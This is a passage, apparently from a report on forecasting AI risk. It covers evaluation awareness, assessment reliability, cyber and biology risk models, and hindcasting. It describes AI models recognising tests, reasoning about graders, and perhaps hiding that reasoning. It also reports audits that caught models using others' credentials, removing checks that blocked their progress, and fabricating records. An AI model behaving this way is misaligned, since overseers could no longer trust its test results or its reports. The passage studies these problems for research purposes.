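| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector recognised nearly all of the traditional tests, which ranged from mathematics questions and coding tasks to scenarios that tempt an AI model to deceive. On simulated traffic, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values on real traffic. Deployment simulation therefore comes much closer to real traffic than traditional tests do, at least for chats.

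The detector's figure measures what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, which may be more than it recognises while working. The detector relied largely on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of its mistakes on real traffic involved users who were informally testing ChatGPT or wanted help with schoolwork. Measuring spoken awareness may instead underestimate recognition, because an AI model may recognise a test without writing this down.

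The choice of measure greatly affects a forecast. If GPT-5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, the rate measured in tests would be too low by a factor of about 1.4 using the highest figure for spoken awareness, or nearly 90 using the lowest figure from the detector. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activations, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that these signs may only reflect the format of the prompt. The paper recommends using several measures together.

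Metagaming is broader than recognising a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) explains that an AI model can reason about graders without deciding whether it is in a test, and can be wrong about what they reward. A model might correctly identify an alignment test in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, but wrongly conclude that the graders reward obedience.

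OpenAI tracked metagaming, or reasoning about tests and oversight, through the training of its o3 model. During a stage that rewarded problem-solving and included no alignment tests, o3's explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. After later safety training, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test that tempted o3 to falsify records. Misbehaviour in the second test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether o3 stopped reasoning about oversight in that test or only stopped writing such reasoning down. A fall in written awareness is therefore poor evidence that an AI model recognises fewer tests.

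### The bias can run in either direction

People usually worry that AI models behave better when they recognise a test, and that the test therefore understates the danger. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, offers some support for this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test in its reasoning, and in 39% of the others. Two other models with publicly available weights showed a difference in the same direction.

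This difference would change a forecast only modestly. If an AI model suspected a test in a third of the tasks, the overall unsafe rate would be 34%, not far below 39%. Suspicion may not be the cause of the difference, since an obvious hazard could both reveal the test and make the danger easier to avoid. In one episode, the AI model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but then concluded that it was probably supposed to pour the liquid, and did so.

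An experimenter can separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of the task by adding a cue to some prompts and leaving the rest unchanged. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) used an explicit statement that the prompt tested alignment. When the statement was included, the AI models used a lower and narrower part of the rating scale to judge wars. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. This is good evidence that telling a model the purpose of a test can change its answers. But few real tests include such an explicit statement, and the experiment measured opinions about wars, not actions.

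Recognising that an environment is artificial could also make an AI model behave worse. If an agent concludes that a server is fake, it may do things to it that it would not do to a real one, and the test will overstate the danger. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) calls this recognition "simulation awareness" and treats it separately from recognising the purpose of a test. The investigation followed a July 2026 security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Most of the AI models it tested considered, in a majority of samples, whether services such as GitHub were simulated. They often described the same services as real elsewhere in the same transcript, so it may be impossible to divide conversations neatly into those a model took for a test and those it took for real.

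A study by Hsu and Arnesen, published in November 2026, provides the clearest evidence that a test can make AI models look worse than they do in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how the researchers tested whether six AI models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real Codex use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being in a test appeared in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

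The AI models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than recognising that it was a test. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as a file or a web page. A genuine warning in a file can look much the same, so a model trying to resist prompt injection may ignore it.

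A wrong guess may not explain the whole gap. The success rate across all attempts was 46.1%. If that is a simple average over the six AI models, their average in real use was between 56% and 84%, so the models may have fallen short of their real-use average even when they guessed correctly. The cases that led to a wrong guess may also have contained more suspicious-looking warnings, which an AI model might have ignored whatever it thought about the test. OpenAI says more cautiously that what an AI model thinks a test measures "can help explain this gap". Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could only approximately match test cases with real ones, and that six AI models are too few for broad conclusions.

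Even the real cases in this study were unusual. The AI models mentioned a test in at least 4.6% of them, whereas OpenAI's earlier post on metagaming reported reasoning about tests in about 0.01% of a sample of its employees' Codex conversations. The two studies used different AI models and methods, but real situations chosen because they resemble a test probably raise more suspicion than ordinary work does.

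A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by always assuming the test was too favourable. In the warnings test, a developer who assumed this would have raised a forecast that was already too high. The developer has to work out the correction by comparing that test with real use, and it may not apply to another test or to the next release.

### When a biased test still ranks AI models correctly

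The AI models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to respect warnings more often in production, according to OpenAI. The test therefore had some *predictive validity*, which for a ranking means that the order of the test scores predicts the order in later use. If every model had scored 20 points lower in the test than in production, the test would have underestimated how often they respect warnings but still ranked them correctly.

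The actual gaps between test and real use differed by up to 27.2 points across models, enough to reverse some rankings. Suppose AI model A scores 50% in the test and B scores 40%. If A does 10 points better in real use and B does 37 points better, A respects 60% of real warnings and B respects 77%. With gaps this uneven, a model would have needed a test lead of more than 27.2 points to guarantee a lead in real use.

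Six AI models also provide little evidence about whether a test ranks models correctly in general. They form 15 pairs, and a test with no predictive validity would put at least 12 of them in the right order about 7% of the time. The chance falls below 5% only for 13 or more correct pairs. A ranking of more models would be more informative, but only if someone had measured how often each model showed the behaviour in real use, and companies rarely publish those rates.

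Comparing test results from successive releases is especially risky because later AI models may be better at recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean "we are losing ground".

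The formula shows how he could be right. Suppose two AI models behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, and both misbehave in 1% of test cases. If the older one recognises half of the tests and the newer one 80%, their rates of misbehaviour in unrecognised conversations are 2% and 5%, so the newer one misbehaves two and a half times as often in real use. But his conclusion holds only if recognising a test improves behaviour. If a newer model recognised more tests but misjudged their purpose, as in the warnings study, it could behave better in real use than the older one despite having the same test score.

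### Making tests harder to recognise

An AI model can recognise a test from its environment or from its task. An artificial environment might contain a computer with no history or a website that responds oddly, and better software can fix such faults. UK AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could not reliably tell real deployment data from the same kinds of tasks run in its improved test environment. But when asked, they could still reliably distinguish alignment tests from harmless deployment data, because of the tasks themselves.

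Disguising the task is harder, because a test of whether an AI model will sabotage research has to give it an opportunity for sabotage, and such opportunities may be rare in ordinary work. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by taking its tasks from users, but a random sample of those tasks will contain few opportunities for sabotage.

Developers can also limit what an AI model learns about tests during training, or suppress its awareness of being tested. If suppression works by altering the model, the developer is testing a slightly different model from the one it will release. To forecast the released model's behaviour from the results, the developer must show that the alteration changed nothing else.

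Anthropic has based some recent tests on transcripts of real work inside the company and run them on realistic infrastructure, according to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Business Standard's account of the company's 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic also accepts that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

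### Tests that end too soon

An AI model's behaviour in tests might not carry over to real use even if it never recognised that it was being tested, because most tests are shorter and simpler than the work people give it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argues in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how an AI model behaves in real situations. In its example, a user seeks help with a romance scam by claiming to be helping a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question can look harmless even though the whole conversation suggests a plan to exploit vulnerable people.

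Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This is stricter than grading one reply, and it gives a failure rate per conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, about 10% of ten-reply conversations will fail. A developer who uses this rate as a forecast must also grade whole conversations after release, because comparing it with a rate per reply would make the forecast in this example look about ten times too high.

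The simulated user also has to resemble real ones. If it presses harder than most people do, the test will overstate the failure rate, and if it gives up too easily, the test will understate it. A developer could check this by comparing simulated conversations with real ones about the same subject.

A developer could forecast refusal rates perfectly and still learn little about safety. An AI model that refuses every question about suicide will score well, but a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful assistance.

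Many tests ask an AI model to describe its values or say what it would do in a hypothetical situation, without giving it anything to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers may be a poor basis for judging AI systems across real deployments. A description of what an agent would do doesn't account for its tools or its many chances to act.

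OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company of an AI model trained for very long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end, then restored limited access. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Running the old tests more often would not have created those opportunities, so even a very precise failure rate from those tests could have missed the new failures.

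### What a passed assessment is worth

Before a release, a developer may also want to know whether the AI model is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the developer's intentions in ways that matter. An alignment assessment combines many tests to reach a judgement. Its value depends on *assessment reliability*, which here means the chance that it would detect misalignment in a misaligned model, not the repeatability of its results.

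Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should reassure the developer. Write π for the probability of misalignment before the assessment, d for the detection rate, and f for the chance that the assessment raises a false alarm about a sound AI model. After a pass:

probability of misalignment = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose π is 5% and there are no false alarms. Out of 1,000 such AI models, 50 are misaligned. An assessment with a detection rate of 50% catches 25 of them and passes the other 25, along with the 950 sound models. So 25 of the 975 models that pass are misaligned.

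| Detection rate | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 0.26% |

An assessment that catches half of all misaligned AI models roughly halves the risk, while one that catches 95% reduces it by a factor of 19. Both can produce the same clean report, so a developer who publishes the report without an estimated detection rate leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

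False alarms hardly change these figures, but they matter when an AI model fails the test. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a model that fails has a 50% chance of being misaligned. The developer would have good reason to investigate but could not yet conclude that the model was misaligned.

Evaluation awareness can reduce an assessment's detection rate without this showing in the result. Suppose an AI model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and an assessment catches 95% of misaligned models that don't recognise it and 10% of those that do. If half of the misaligned models recognise it, the overall detection rate is 52.5%, and a pass leaves a 2.4% chance of misalignment instead of 0.26%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case from an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an AI model because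 spoken evaluation awareness had made its tests unreliable. This was sensible, since if the detection rate is unknown, a pass could leave a 5% chance of misalignment almost anywhere between 5% and close to zero.

Repeating an assessment helps only if the repeats miss misaligned AI models for different reasons. Two independent assessments that each catch half of misaligned models will together catch 75% of them. If 5% of models are misaligned and every aligned model passes, a model that passes both assessments has a 1.3% chance of being misaligned. If the same misaligned models recognise both assessments as tests and pass them, the second assessment adds nothing.

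Anthropic says in its Risk Report that it intends to maintain parallel lines of argument rather than rely only on more realistic tests. Monitoring after release could provide one such argument, because it can catch misbehaviour that tests missed. But Anthropic also says that its models may know more about how it monitors them than its researchers believe. If so, confidence in both the tests and the monitoring could fall for the same reason, and treating them as independent would make the overall case look stronger than it is.

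A developer can estimate the detection rate by training some AI models to have known flaws and counting how many of the flaws assessors find without being told what they are. If the assessors find ten out of ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. At that rate, a pass would leave a 1.3% chance of misalignment. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95%, the assessors would have to find all of 59 planted flaws.

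Even that result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones. A deliberately planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises unnoticed, and the next release may recognise tests better than the models in the trial did. The assessors also need to examine some sound models without knowing in advance which ones they are. Otherwise they could score perfectly by reporting a flaw every time.

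Catching real flaws gives much weaker evidence. OpenAI says its auditing agents have caught AI models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These discoveries show that the audits can find serious problems, but they don't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many problems the audits missed.

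## From model behaviour to harm

Knowing exactly how often an AI model would help with a cyberattack is not enough to predict the damage. The damage also depends on how many criminals use the AI model, how often they attack, how well their victims defend themselves and how much a successful attack costs. A risk model assigns a number to each of these factors and combines them into an expected harm, usually for one year.

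SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published one of the first detailed attempts to link model behaviour to harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of cyberattacks, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs. They included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably, and they say that covering much more of cybercrime would take many more models. A developer therefore cannot use these nine to estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime as a whole.

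### Four numbers and their product

Each of the nine risk models has the same form:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues estimate the four inputs once for a world without useful AI and again for a world in which attackers have it. Researchers call the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI model, compared with the same person without it, *uplift*. The numbers in this example are invented:

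| Input | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected annual harm | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7 |

No input rises by more than 50%, but the expected harm nearly triples. This increase, $34 million a year, is the harm due to AI.

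The chance of success is the hardest input to estimate in one go, so Murray and colleagues split it into steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every required step does:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before)

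Experts have to estimate the chance of success at each stage for attackers who have already completed the previous step, because multiplying average success rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and always complete both steps of a two-step attack, while the other half never complete either. The true chance of success is 50%, but multiplying the two average success rates gives 25%. The chances combine differently when an attacker can try several techniques and needs only one to work. If two techniques have independent chances of 30% and 20%, at least one works 44% of the time.

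This structure treats every step as a complete success or a complete failure. Real attacks can fail halfway and still be expensive, for example when a gang copies a company's files but fails to encrypt them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this simplification.

### Estimating the world without AI

The scenario they document most fully concerns ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data and encrypt their systems. The baseline estimate is:

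10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues reach the figure of ten groups through a chain of assumptions. They start with 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, and that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software vulnerability, which leaves roughly ten groups. The figure of 700 is itself a guess, although the largest ransomware operation is known to have had 193 affiliates at its peak. They give a plausible range of 1 to 40 for the final number.

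The 6.4% chance of success rests on similar judgements. The estimates are 65% for moving between machines, 90% for collecting the data, 90% for controlling the malware remotely and 80% for the final encryption. Multiplied together, these give 42%, so the remaining steps must have a combined chance of about 15%. Some of the evidence is indirect. For example, the 80% for encryption is a judgement based on a report that 58% of backups fail during recovery and on what other defences a small company might have.

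The damage estimate assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack, and adds $650,000 for recovery. Surveys and incident reports support these figures, but the sources often differ severalfold. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline, and Murray and colleagues usually accepted the expert's proposed changes. They concede that someone who is given a finished set of numbers may change them too little.

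They also made a rough plausibility check. Their inputs imply that the ten groups collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. Scaling that up to everyone they believe works in the business gives about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This is mildly reassuring about ransoms, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage. The check does not cover recovery costs, and it would miss errors that cancel out. There is a separate dispute about whether risk models should be required to match past totals.

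### From a benchmark score to an attacker's chances

To add AI, Murray and colleagues need to know how each input changes as AI models become more capable. They measure capability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. An AI model's level is the hardest task it can solve, and experts estimate what an attacker could do with an AI model at that level.

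SaferAI first tried this on a single step, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then described five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how the chance would change if each were the hardest task that the group's AI model could solve. The experts estimated a 30–35% chance with the AI models of the time and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The experts had 15 minutes per task and disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded two for misreading the question.

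The researchers approached 43 experts for the nine risk models, and nine took part. These nine covered only the scenario of ransomware against small companies, because the work is slow. Each expert has to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons in an online workshop and estimate everything again. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts do not have to agree. This process is a version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s.

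Some of the mistakes that remained were basic. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for the same input, and another gave identical answers for every level of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average reported more uncertainty. Some did, but for others, distance from the average and reported uncertainty were almost unrelated.

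The link between benchmark and input is sometimes very loose. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access. The researchers used Cybench for ransom payments because it includes cryptography tasks, but they note that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. They also assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards and leave out any improvement in defences. Both choices make the estimated harm higher than it would be if safeguards worked or defenders adapted.

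Benchmarks also become less informative as AI models improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reused SaferAI's structure but rejected Cybench as an indicator because AI models could by then solve about 93% of it. Once an AI model can solve the hardest task in the mapping, the estimates stop rising. Two such models would get the same inputs even if one were much more useful to an attacker.

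### Combining the estimates

The multiplication has to use the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses. Murray and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each input from an expert's range, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times to get a spread of possible annual harms.

Each round takes all its inputs from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave both the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker unchanged, and another thinks it will multiply each by four. Drawing from one expert at a time gives a combined multiplier of 1 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8.5. Drawing each input from a random expert would lower the average to 6.25, because it would often pair one expert's low estimate with the other's high one.

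The shape of a range can matter as much as the best guess. For counts and amounts of money, the researchers use a distribution whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. If an expert narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, even though the most likely number is still 10. The same narrowing in three inputs would reduce the expected harm by 59%.

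In the published results, expected harm with the best AI models of late 2025 rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for espionage by states and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The estimators thought that AI tools might mislead or slow down a skilled attacker, and they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Because part of the fall comes from how the estimators drew their ranges, it doesn't by itself show that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

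### How far the errors compound

In the invented example, the expected harm with AI was $54 million. If all four inputs were half their true values, the true figure would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as high, or $864 million. If all four were twice their true values, it would be $3.4 million, which is less than the baseline.

Some inputs may be too high and others too low. If each of the four inputs were equally likely to be twice or half its true value, independently of the others, the errors would cancel exactly in 6 of the 16 possible combinations, make the total wrong by a factor of four in 8, and make it wrong by a factor of sixteen in 2. But the errors in a risk model's inputs are seldom independent. The same experts estimate all the inputs from the same two benchmarks, so an expert who overrates what a benchmark score means will probably do so for every input.

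Splitting the chance of success into steps also lets small errors compound. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a true 70% chance of success, and an expert estimates 75% for each, which most people would consider a good estimate. The true chance of completing the attack is 2.8%, but the estimate is 5.6%, so this input alone is wrong by a factor of two.

Some errors matter less for comparisons than for estimates of total harm. If there are twice as many groups as the baseline assumes, both with and without AI, the ratio of 2.7 in the example is still right, but the added harm is $68 million instead of $34 million. An error in the uplift distorts both figures.

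The uplift is also the part with the weakest checks:

| Part of the risk model | Basis | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inputs | Threat reports, surveys, past cases | One expert per scenario, plus a rough comparison with total ransoms |
| Level of the AI model | Benchmark scores | Others can repeat the test |
| Uplift for ransomware against small companies | Judgement of nine experts | Discussion and a second round of estimates |
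| Uplift for the other eight scenarios | Estimates by an AI model | One expert looked for implausible values |
| Expected harm with AI | Multiplication of the above | None against real losses |

Murray and colleagues state that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to any of these increases. They do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, and they describe the results as illustrations, not forecasts. However, they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which kind of attack defenders should prepare for first. That is reasonable where the question depends mainly on the structure or the baseline. A ranking of scenarios by uplift is less trustworthy because it depends on untested judgements.

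### When AI models replace the experts

The eight scenarios without a human panel relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five characters, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The ransomware scenario had both kinds of panel, so the researchers could compare them. The AI-simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of counts and amounts of money were up to 70% lower.

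These differences also multiply. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each half the human experts' estimates, the estimated total harm is an eighth of theirs. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues therefore accept that the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be systematically too low. This assumes that the human experts were closer to the truth, but nobody knows whether they were.

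In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts against known benchmark scores. (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI study.) They took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for many AI agents, hid one score at a time and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the others. The estimates from the two leading AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became nearly useless, so the panels had evidently relied on prior information about the agents.

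This calibrates the panels on known benchmark scores, which is a different task from estimating harm. A score on a familiar test can be compared with many similar scores, but there are no similar figures for the effect of AI on the number of ransomware gangs. Even among the benchmark predictions, the largest error on one benchmark was for agents better than any the panel had seen, and a developer about to release a new AI model often has to assess such a system. The panels' stated ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz present accuracy on such tasks as necessary but not sufficient for an estimator to be reliable.

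They also compared simulated panels with human ones. On the malware question from SaferAI's first study, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the two human groups by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. How closely a model agrees with experts therefore depends a good deal on which experts are asked. On the later ransomware study, the simulated panels again matched the human ones on probabilities but differed on counts. In a replication of a study of melting ice sheets, the simulated panels' estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half those of the human scientists.

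One disagreement turned out to be a misunderstanding. According to the briefing on ransoms, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. They could find and fix the problem quickly because the simulated panel had written down its reasoning and they could rerun it at little cost, which is an advantage over a panel of busy specialists.

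In a simulated panel, different characters played by the same AI model give similar estimates. Their estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, and by only 0.5 after they had seen a summary of each other's views. Estimates from the same character played by different AI models still differed by 4.4 points. Five characters played by one AI model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and a narrow spread among them is poor evidence that the estimate is precise.

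### Testing whole attacks

One advantage of a risk model is that researchers can replace its guesses with measurements one at a time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks partly for this reason. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which, so new evidence about one quantity updates the estimates of those connected to it. SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks.

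Researchers can measure an AI model's chance of succeeding at a cyberattack by letting it attack a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues use results from one such test, in which compromising a corporate network takes 32 steps. None of the AI models they list from before April 2026 completed all 32. GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Because the test covers the whole attack, researchers don't have to assume how one step depends on another, and experts don't have to guess ten separate probabilities.

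With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The rate also rises with the amount of computation, so it depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend. Unlike the simulated network, a real company has staff who may notice the intrusion. Anterola and colleagues treat the results as the best public indicator of capability but not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

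The other inputs in their risk model have less support. They describe the attack volumes, success probabilities and adjustments for different kinds of release as their own unverified assumptions. For total harm from cybercrime, they use a figure of $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They base their proposed safety threshold on the first complete attacks in the simulated network so that it would still hold if the dollar figures changed. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number.

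Real attacks can also provide evidence about a forecast's inputs. In SaferAI's baseline, a ten-person ransomware group succeeds about 13 times a year. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to run an extortion campaign across 17 organisations in one month. Attackers with AI would be far more productive than the baseline groups if this case were typical, but it became known because it was remarkable, and nobody counted the people who tried the same thing and failed.

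### Novices in a biology laboratory

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have an AI model with similar people who don't. A randomized trial provides this comparison, unlike a simulated network or a famous case. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned each person either to use AI models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet alone.

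Of the people with AI, 4 of 77 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) of those without. The main result showed no sign of the large uplift that someone might have inferred from AI models' good scores on written biology tests at the time.

So few people finished that only a very large effect could be detected in the trial's main result, which therefore does not establish that the uplift was zero. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have cut the chance of success to less than a quarter or nearly tripled it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

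The individual tasks give more information because more people completed them. The group with AI did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

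Someone building a risk model should therefore enter a range that includes both no effect and a doubling, and should use it only for novices with AI models of that generation. Later AI models may help more, and a trained biologist may benefit more or less than a beginner. The trial also covers only one step between model behaviour and harm, and does not measure how many people would make an attempt or how much harm a success would do.

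### Real patients and simulated ones

Medical advice is easier to study, because many people already ask chatbots about their health and researchers can test the advice without danger. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used any other source they liked.

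When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the AI models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases and did no better than the control group at either part of the task. A developer who had used the first figure to forecast the second would have overestimated it by a factor of almost three. The error is larger when measured in failures, which are what cause harm. The models alone failed to name a relevant condition in about 5% of cases, while people using them failed in more than 65%, about 13 times as often.

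The AI model's medical knowledge failed to reach users' final answers for two reasons. Users often left out details that the model needed, so even GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of its conversations. Many users then didn't include the right suggestion in their final answer. A test of medical knowledge covers neither problem, because the question contains the necessary details and the model's reply counts as the answer.

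Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, which named a relevant condition about 60% of the time. This was closer to the real participants' results than the AI models' unaided performance, but still far too optimistic. The researchers concluded that neither medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures of real people. An AI model playing a patient probably describes symptoms more completely than a worried person does and pays closer attention to the reply. The tests of long conversations that Anthropic recommends also depend on simulated users, so they may be too optimistic for the same reason.

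Benchmark scores can also understate a system's benefits. *Position*, a conference paper on AI in medicine, points out that some systems with modest benchmark scores have benefited patients, while many with strong scores on past data have failed in practice. It recommends using benchmarks only to pick promising candidates, and studies of actual use to decide whether to deploy them.

Such studies are possible for medical advice, but much harder for deliberate attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack a weapons manufacturer with and without AI. A trial can also measure only existing AI models, and by the time it ends the developer may be preparing to release a more capable one. SaferAI uses benchmark scores and expert judgement because these can at least be extended to AI models that nobody has built yet, although nobody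 can check the extension until those models are built.

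## Whether a forecasting model must first reproduce past outcomes

Researchers can test a forecasting model on a past period, even though they cannot check its forecasts about AI models that do not exist yet. They give it only the information that was available at the time, then compare its output with what happened. This is *retrospective validation*, also called hindcasting or backtesting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, calls it the standard way to establish that a risk model is accurate. People disagree about whether a forecasting model must pass this test before anyone may rely on it.

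To state the requirement exactly, write F for the forecasting model's result for a past period, O for the observed outcome, and k for the largest factor error that the decision can tolerate. The forecasting model passes if:

O / k ≤ F ≤ k × O

If the past total is 120 incidents and the tolerance factor k is 2, any result from 60 to 240 is a pass. The testers have to choose k before they see the result. They also have to decide how far the test period should differ from the data used to build the forecasting model, and this usually matters more than the choice of k.

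### From fitting old data to predicting new data

The weakest version of the requirement is only that a forecasting model fit the data its makers already used. A flexible enough formula can always do this. For example, a cubic equation has four adjustable numbers, so it can exactly fit any four yearly incident totals. If the totals for four successive years were 100, 130, 120 and 170, the cubic would forecast 380 incidents for the fifth. The perfect fit is no evidence for that forecast, since the cubic would have fit any other four totals just as well.

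Stricter versions keep some of the outcomes away from the people who build the forecasting model:

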